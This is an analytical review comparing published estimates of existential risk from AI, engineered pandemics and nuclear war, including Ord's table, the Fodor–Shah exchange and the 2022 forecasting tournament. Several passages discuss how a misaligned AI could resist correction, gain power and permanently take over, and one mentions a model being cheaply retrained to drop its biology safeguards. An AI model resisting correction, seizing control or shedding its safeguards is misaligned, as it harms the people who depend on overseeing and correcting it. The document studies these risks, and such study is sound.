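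A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* worried that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster seem inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing must eventually reach the black ball. That is true only if the urn contains one, which Bostrom leaves open. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that invention isn't a blind draw. Technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map them, identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. Biologists have arguably done this with mirror bacteria. But this works only if people foresee the danger and agree to avoid it, and a good map would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

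### Nielsen's argument that obedient AI is dangerous

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, builds on Bostrom's hypothesis. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and Michael Nielsen thinks that arguments about whether it will escape control miss the main danger, which is the power it would give to whoever or whatever was using it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nature may contain "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people.
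2. A deep understanding of nature brings dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of medicine, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
3. Superintelligent AI would find such recipes sooner and greatly reduce the skill needed to use them.
4. Safeguards on some AI systems won't keep the recipes from everyone, because other people will build systems without them.
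5. So superintelligence threatens humanity even if every system does exactly what its users ask.

To support the point about safeguards, Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to be much more helpful with dangerous biology. Armed forces are also unlikely to accept AI that refuses to discuss weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that today's models already raise the danger, so the claim that AI makes weapons easier to build no longer depends entirely on future systems.

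If Nielsen is right, AI overlaps so much with the other threats that ranking them against each other makes little sense. People who find a robot uprising absurd would also be wrong to conclude that AI poses no existential risk. More controversially, Nielsen fears that many people working on alignment at leading AI companies have made extinction more likely, but desperately hopes to be wrong. Nielsen's reason is that the alignment technique that made ChatGPT polite also made it a successful product and helped start a race to build stronger systems.

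The weakest part of the argument is its first premise. Nielsen says that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. The candidates, such as mirror bacteria, would currently take years of work and expensive equipment, and even excellent instructions don't supply the equipment. A technology that killed 90% of people would fall short of extinction, and an obedient AI wouldn't pursue the survivors unless its user asked it to. Nielsen's case is therefore stronger for catastrophe than for extinction, while the argument about an adaptive enemy is stronger for extinction.

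Nielsen's conclusion about alignment is also stronger than the premises support. If uncontrolled AI and widely available weapons are both serious dangers, solving one of them still has value. Alignment work would be a mistake only if it increased the danger from weapons by more than it reduced the danger from uncontrolled AI, and Nielsen doesn't measure either effect.

### Whether defences can keep up

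Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society adapts as dangerous technologies develop. People usually meet a small version of a problem first and respond to it. Damage to the ozone layer, for example, led to a treaty phasing out the chemicals responsible. Governments could control laboratory equipment, companies could screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and the police could watch for plots. Defenders would also have superintelligent AI, and they would far outnumber attackers. If defences develop alongside threats, a recipe for ruin may no longer work by the time anyone can use it.

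History supports fairly well the view that people learn to manage dangerous technologies. Nielsen concedes that for every failure such as leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power would probably have expected ruin, and would not have imagined courts and democracy.

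Nielsen replies that the past successes depended on having enough time. Sometimes a new technology arrives so abruptly that it surprises even experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Bostrom adds that institutions can take decades to agree, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Defence can also be harder than attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) takes this view of engineered pandemics, although respirators and clean air would work against many diseases that nobody had yet identified.

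Cappelen and colleagues also worry about what they call equilibrium fluctuation. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, there will be periods when some new ability has no defence. If each such period carries a 1% chance of destruction, the total chance over 50 of them is about 40%. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in each period, but people who had survived 20 of them might have learned to make the next one shorter or safer.

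How AI ranks against other threats depends largely on how fast it could advance research. Defences have worked well against technologies that took decades to spread, but nobody has tested them against a machine that could do decades of research in a year. The same machine could design vaccines and detectors just as fast, but an attacker might need to succeed only once, and people would still have to manufacture the defences and persuade one another to use them.

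## Estimates published by individual researchers since 2008

Researchers have been putting numbers on these threats for years. An early set comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks held in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The participants were mainly academics who studied such dangers, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many of them answered. These were the median answers:

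| Cause | At least a billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including nuclear ones | 30% | 4% |
| The largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars alone | 10% | 1% |
| The largest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| The largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Everything together | not asked | 19% |

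Respondents rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction, tied with nanotechnology weapons, which few people now worry about. They thought nuclear war and engineered pandemics were more likely than AI to kill a billion people. Their median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction were equal, which suggests they thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would nearly always kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median estimate for extinction was a tenth of the estimate for a billion deaths. The 2022 tournament found a similar pattern.

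The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. People also tend to give a higher total when they see the possible causes listed one by one. Still, the answers are roughly consistent. If the causes are independent, the separate extinction medians combine to about 16%, which leaves a few percentage points of the 19% for dangers that weren't on the list, such as a totalitarian world government.

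The participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology. Others wanted crash programmes to develop them, so that the right people would have them first and could use them against other catastrophic risks.

### Ord's figures

The best-known estimates are the ones Ord published in *The Precipice* in 2020. They give the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

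| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord gives roughly even odds that AI able to outperform people at almost everything will arrive within the century, so his 1 in 10 estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. He thinks nobody knows how to give such a system human values, and that a system with the wrong aims would resist correction. He considers an AI seizing control of the future the most plausible scenario, but also mentions people gradually handing over power.

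Ord based his estimate for engineered pandemics less on past weapons than on what another hundred years of progress in biology might make possible. Thorstad objected mostly that little argument supports this figure. Ord rated the risk from nuclear war much lower because he saw no known pathway to extinction and knew of no solid story about how a war could permanently end civilisation.

Much of the climate risk in Ord's estimate came from the possibility that the planet is unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote the book, the UN's climate panel thought doubling the amount in the air would probably cause between 1.5 and 4.5 °C of warming, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The 1 in 1,000 estimate covers only catastrophes that climate change causes directly. Ord guessed climate change adds another 0.1 to 1 percentage points by making other dangers worse, for example by raising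 international tension.

The table also gives a rough figure for everything except AI. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the chance of avoiding AI catastrophe multiplied by the chance of avoiding the rest. The remainder is then

$$1-\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{6}}{1-\tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 7.4\%$$

Combining Ord's separate entries for risks other than AI gives nearly 9% instead, because he rounded them. Nuclear war contributes almost nothing to this total. About three-fifths comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, and most of the rest from engineered pandemics. So if Ord is right, most of the danger apart from AI comes from things that nobody has identified or that few people study.

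The 7% and 9% figures are not estimates of the risk in a world that never builds advanced AI. Such a world would have no AI-assisted pandemics, which Ord discusses under pandemics, but it would also lack any defences that AI might have provided.

Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". With that margin, the risk from AI ranges from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. The risk from nuclear war would be at most about 1 in 330, below both ranges.

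In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the researcher Michael Aird says that accuracy to within a factor of 3 would be surprisingly precise for such a subject. He also points out that large errors can't go equally far in both directions. A risk that Ord puts at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower, but it can't be a hundred times higher.

### What had changed by 2024

In his 2024 talk, Ord said that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen overall. He gave no new numbers. His earlier estimates were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of 10, and none of the risks had changed that much.

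Climate risk fell partly because countries were emitting less than the worst scenarios had assumed, and partly because the UN panel had narrowed its likely range for warming to 2.5–4 °C. According to Ord, the lower emissions made the world safer, whereas the narrower range only showed that it had been safer all along.

Nuclear risk rose because Russia invaded Ukraine and arsenals looked likely to grow. Funding for preventing nuclear war also fell sharply when the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of it, withdrew.

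Covid exposed weak institutions, and Ord was surprised by how little Britain and the United States spent afterwards on preparing for something worse. But several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years. He was also excited about cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can spot a new pathogen in waste water, two defences that would work against unfamiliar diseases. Language models increased the risk by making it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer a pathogen.

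The scenario in Ord's book was based on AI systems that learned to win games against an opponent. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which weren't inherently agents and had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord thought the difficulty was now making AI care about human values, rather than teaching it about them. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously. But the largest companies in the world were now racing one another, and he feared they would push their laboratories into riskier releases.

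### A rival calculation

Ord doesn't show how he arrived at his numbers, and he says they reflect more than the arguments in the book. In a long 2020 review on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, James Fodor objected that this makes the numbers impossible to check, and he gave his own estimates. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord did, and the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower. Aird (2020) includes Fodor's estimates in a database of published estimates.

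Fodor reached the pandemic figure by multiplying five steps, each given the ones before it:

1. A pathogen able to kill everyone is biologically possible (1%).
2. People become able to make it within the century (10%).
3. Somebody makes and releases it (20%).
4. Public health measures fail in every major country (10%).
5. Medicine fails to produce a treatment or vaccine in time (10%).

The third step would be harder than it sounds, because a group would have to test the pathogen on large numbers of people in different climates without attracting attention. A state might manage that, but Fodor saw little reason for one to try. A secret pathogen doesn't deter anyone, and proving that it existed might give enemies enough information to prepare defences.

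Will Bradshaw, who replied on biology, agreed that killing everyone with a pandemic would be extremely hard at present but thought Fodor was far too confident in choosing 1%. Evolution hasn't produced such a pathogen, he argued, but it doesn't select for one, and engineers may become much better at searching for one. He also pointed out that states have built indiscriminate biological weapons whether or not it made strategic sense. Fodor chose the five percentages by translating "very unlikely" into 1% and "unlikely" into 10%, and said nobody should take the results very seriously.

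Fodor estimated the risk from AI in four steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed them and offered other figures, including some for a version with many AI systems acting together.

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at nearly everything arrives this century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to take over | 10% | 10% for this step and the next together |
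| It has a reason to take over | 10% | included above |
| The takeover kills everyone or is permanent | 10% | 99% |
| Result | 0.05% | About 8% |

Shah's estimate is about 160 times higher than Fodor's, although they differ little on whether the AI will arrive. The middle steps account for a factor of ten of that difference. Fodor argued that intelligence alone doesn't bring power, since history's most powerful dictators weren't the greatest minds of their time. Fodor added that they depended on loyalty and fear, which a machine without a body might struggle to inspire. Shah answered that a future AI could be superhuman at whatever mental ability does let someone dominate the world. Shah thought that many AI systems could almost certainly take over if they wanted to and coordinated, so most of the doubt was about whether they would want to. Shah considered a single AI acting alone less dangerous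 and put that case at about 1%.

The last step accounts for the other factor of ten. Fodor thought an AI's aims might change, as human societies' values have, so a bad takeover needn't last. Shah gave less than a 1% chance that an AI hostile enough to subjugate people would later change its mind and stop. Fodor is right that nothing guarantees permanence, but 10% seems low when the AI would control whether anyone could change it.

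Fodor's figures make AI 250 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, while Ord's make it only three times as dangerous. Someone could therefore reject both of Ord's numbers and still agree with their order. (The comparison flatters biology slightly less than it should, because Fodor's pandemic figure covers only extinction and the AI figure also covers permanent domination.)

### Different questions behind similar numbers

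Aird points out the same problem in Ord's estimates. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so Ord's 10% for AI and the 2008 survey's 5% don't measure the same thing. Ord's AI figure could be twice as high simply because he counted more outcomes, and his period also ends about 20 years later.

Aird collected the estimates from many people and warns that most entries under a heading don't cover exactly the same event. For example, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) estimated the chance that civilisation collapses permanently or all human life ends.

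| Estimate | What it covers | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0 to 10% | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI and extinction from pathogens, within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.0002% | None |

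Most of these sources rank AI as the greatest risk, though Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI is too wide to place it in the order. The probabilities also vary widely. For all risks combined, the philosopher William MacAskill gave about 1% for this century, while Ord gave 17% for the next hundred years.

David Denkenberger of ALLFED, a charity that plans for global food disasters, put the risk from nuclear war much higher in a 2018 model. He estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year. At a constant rate, that would be about 25% over a century, well above Ord's figure for AI. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 survey, adapted the model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% a century.

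Denkenberger's figure is an expected loss, so it also counts wars that humanity survives with a worse future. A 50% chance of losing half of humanity's potential would count as 25%, even if nobody thought extinction possible. The estimate of the damage came from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger. This is weak evidence for ranking nuclear war first, but it makes a reasonable case for counting the lasting damage from a war that people survive.

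### Warnings from inside the AI companies

The most prominent recent estimates come from people who build AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quotes him as saying that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger was talking about future systems, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that he considered the current risk low.

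Hubinger's claim is much stronger than Ord's. Ord gave 10% for any existential catastrophe from AI over a century, whereas Hubinger gave at least as high a figure for extinction alone over a decade. Much of the risk Hubinger described may come from the transition to advanced AI, so it would be wrong to apply his figure to each following decade.

Other well-known estimates are similar in size but refer to different outcomes. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction and says Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without anyone dying. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human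 extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but gives no number.

People inside these companies are worth listening to because they know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. Some of Ord's reassurance from 2024 is also less convincing now. He noted that language models weren't inherently agents, but AI became far more autonomous in the year before these warnings. Hubinger's statement seems unlikely to have been marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, as some people claimed. He was announcing that his employer has no plan for controlling its product, and influential people in AI had been giving similar figures for years.

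A better reason for caution is that people often choose to work on AI safety because they already think AI is very dangerous, so their estimates don't represent the views of everyone with the same technical knowledge. The estimates also don't help much in ranking the risks, because they cover only AI. Coxon compared AI with all other human activities but gave no numbers for pandemics or nuclear war.

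### How much weight the numbers can bear

Several researchers have given figures of about 10% for AI, but for different things. Ord used it for existential catastrophe over a century, Hubinger used "over 10%" for extinction within a decade, and in 2019 Christiano used it for the share of the future's value that people could expect to lose through failures of alignment. Careful measurements of such different things would probably differ more. Axios suggests that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Christiano called his own 10% "kind of a random number" and said that anyone who asked again would get different figures. Stuart Armstrong gave 50%, 40% and 33% in a single interview for the chance of humanity not surviving AI.

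The estimates aren't independent. Aird warns that many of the people who made them had talked at length or seen one another's figures. Where their estimates agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

No one can check estimates of AI risk against past deaths. As the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, deaths caused by AI so far reflect current technology, not the future technology that people worry about.

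Ranking uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate whichever threat comes first, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten threats each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate has a one in four chance of being ten times too high. The chance that at least one is too high is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, so the threat ranked first will nearly always appear to have a risk of 1 in 100. Threats with less evidence are more likely to rank first by mistake, which is a reason to lower the estimate for AI by more than the one for nuclear war. How much more is unknown, because nobody knows how large the errors are. If AI really is far more dangerous than the other threats, it will still come first after the correction.

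*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments shouldn't use these forecasts at all. The argument is persuasive as a warning against setting budgets by whether the risk is 3% or 10%. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on AI safety, disease and nuclear weapons, and those decisions depend on guesses about risk even if nobody states a probability. When forecasters write down the steps behind a number, other people can at least find the guess they disagree with, as Shah did with Fodor's estimate.

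## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk and its first results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had many people answer the same questions, which makes it easier to find where they disagree. Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, had applied for funding the year before with Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified many of the superforecasters. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said they had found no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about long-term threats. Many people cited Ord's table, but it gave only one person's views.

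### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of AI risk had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction. Everyone had to forecast the main threats for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also got a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

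The forecasting had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. After discussion, each person could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams before its members gave their final answers.

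The organisers asked for reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and participants wrote more than five million words. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Clancy needed forecasts of engineered pandemics to judge whether faster science does more good than harm, and considers the tournament's forecasts the best anyone could feasibly produce.

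### Scoring a forecast for 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, which they could check when those years came. They couldn't wait until 2100 to check the longer-term forecasts, and nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

For the later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Reciprocal Scoring* with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win money only if their answers match, so they could all say zero without doing any research and win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches the question properly, their best chance of matching her answer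 is to research it too.

The method did well in a randomised experiment on questions whose answers could be checked. People rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

It also has known weaknesses. A forecaster who believes everyone else is too optimistic can earn more by copying their optimism. Someone with rare information may do better to ignore it, because the others won't have taken it into account. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to deal with the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This works well for a fact in an obscure article, but probably less well for a judgement that takes years of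 study to form.

Tournament participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Their reciprocal score depended on the second set of predictions, and the organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. Participants therefore had good reasons to understand the other group's views, but the tournament relied largely on their honesty to get sincere forecasts for 2100.

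### What the participants predicted

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. In the first four rows, the domain experts are specialists in the threat listed (about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens). The last row covers the experts in every field.

| Threat | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
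|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' estimates for the two kinds of pathogen add up to a 1.8% chance of a biological catastrophe, the lowest of the three main threats. They also considered biological threats the least likely of the three to cause extinction. They thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord ranked engineered pandemics far above nuclear war.

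Biology came last when all the experts judged all three threats. Williams goes further in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post written with the institute, and says every group of participants put it last. The table doesn't fully support that, because the biology experts gave pathogens about a 1% chance of causing extinction, nearly twice the chance the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons. That comparison is less fair, though, since it is between different people, each judging their own subject.

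The order of the risks also depends on the date. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.5% against 0.01%), but only about twice as likely by 2100. The domain experts also put nuclear weapons first for 2030, at 1% against 0.35% for AI, but put AI ahead of them for 2050, at 5% against 3.4%.

The biological forecasts were well below the historical rate. Most teams estimated that about once every 300 years, disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of it happening again by 2100. The superforecasters gave about 3.6% for a natural disease and the biology experts about 8%, lower than the historical rate mainly because medicine has improved. For engineered diseases, their figures were 4% and 10.25%. Many participants doubted that anyone would want a weapon so hard to aim. One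 wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive" for a state to use one on a mass scale.

Participants disagreed about which past events to count when estimating the risk from nuclear weapons. Some counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Others counted zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' and experts' medians differed by only a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe but by more than a factor of seven on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups therefore disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants suspected that nuclear winter research was partly advocacy for arms control, while others thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophe.

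One team argued that it would be hard for an AI to kill everyone, noting that about 10,000 people are thought to live in uncontacted tribes, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team compared such people to raccoons, in that an AI would have no reason to hunt them down.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters still thought humanity would very probably survive the century, so their low estimates didn't depend only on expecting AI to arrive late.

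When asked how they would divide resources for preventing these disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra \$10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when the organisers asked, after the tournament, how they would divide \$50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on prevention yet. They apparently thought AI was the most neglected threat, though not the most likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

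The smallest probabilities need the most caution. Karger says nobody really knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to the institute's surveys of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, since many experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000. It would affect the ranking of threats less if it lowered every estimate by about the same proportion.

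The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. Medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total, and the organisers asked for the total separately. But some participants may also have been allowing for dangers that weren't on the list.

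### The separate survey on engineered pathogens

The organisers left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. Their funders worried that participants debating how a disease might kill billions of people could come up with dangerous ideas and write them down. Participants instead forecast these risks in surveys before and after the tournament, without explaining their forecasts. The main tournament still included questions about a disease killing more than 1% of humanity.

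Biology is harder to compare with the other threats because the AI and nuclear forecasts followed months of debate on those exact questions, while the organisers asked for the pathogen figures in a single round with no debate. Fourteen biology experts answered the first survey, and seven answered the second, which supplies the figures in the table.

After the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by a factor of about ten, while the biology experts' estimate rose slightly. Williams says the same is true among those who answered both surveys, so the changes weren't caused by people dropping out. Without written reasons, it is hard to know why the estimates changed.

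The biology experts' more detailed forecasts make their 1% estimate even harder to interpret. They expected 3.4 biological attacks by 2050 that would each kill more than 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected two. But the experts' median for attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. The experts were much more worried than the superforecasters about extinction, but less worried about the very large attacks that would seem to be a step towards it. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and most of the danger could come after 2050. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two kinds of estimate, or may have been thinking of other routes to extinction, such as an AI that releases a pathogen.

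Clancy used the forecasts for diseases that kill more than 1% of humanity to work out how the yearly risk might change. On Clancy's calculation, both groups expected the yearly risk from engineered pandemics to rise and later fall. The domain experts expected it to fall from 0.41% to 0.13%, and the superforecasters from 0.06% to 0.05%.

### Who the experts were

The tournament experts' estimate of a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone can't be taken as the view of experts in general. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk and through a post on the EA Forum. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted concern about these threats for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, 44% of the experts had spent more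 than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk.

People who choose such work were probably already worried. The institute says its biology experts were probably more concerned about catastrophes than people at an ordinary health security conference. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the group also included policy researchers, two doctors and one professor. Graduate students may know the latest techniques very well, but seven people, some of them perhaps still students, can't represent a whole field.

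The AI group was larger but had a similar problem. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes McCluskey as saying that the experts seemed better informed than politicians or television pundits, but perhaps not by much. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, so this is weak evidence about the rest.

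Many experts also left early. One commenter on the institute's announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments that the risk is high. Nobody tested this, but such an effect could have made the experts' estimates too high even if the organisers had invited a representative group.

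Those who stayed didn't always have good discussions. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the arguments too thinly, and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on one initial pandemic forecast, but often waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten the details by the time they arrived.

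The superforecasters weren't a random sample either, but the organisers chose them for their record of accuracy. Few of them had ties to the movement, so they were less likely to arrive with a settled view of extinction. It may also mean they knew less about the subject.

### The check on 38 questions

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that seems to count each date separately. The results are in its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. This table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

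| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The domain experts did better on all four, though they were still surprised. An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

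For two climate technologies, the experts again expected more change than the superforecasters, and this time it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was \$4.50 and the experts' was \$3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

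Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

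The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks to 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe, but these results gave them no way to tell.

### Whose estimates to trust

Before these results came out, Clancy gave three reasons for trusting the superforecasters more and estimated about a 75% chance that they were right about engineered pandemics.

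People who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from all causes at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the less worried participants understood the other side's arguments better. But Hadshar points out that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and that superforecasters were better only at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future. If people tend to assume that others share their views, anyone with an unusual opinion will score badly, even if the opinion is correct.

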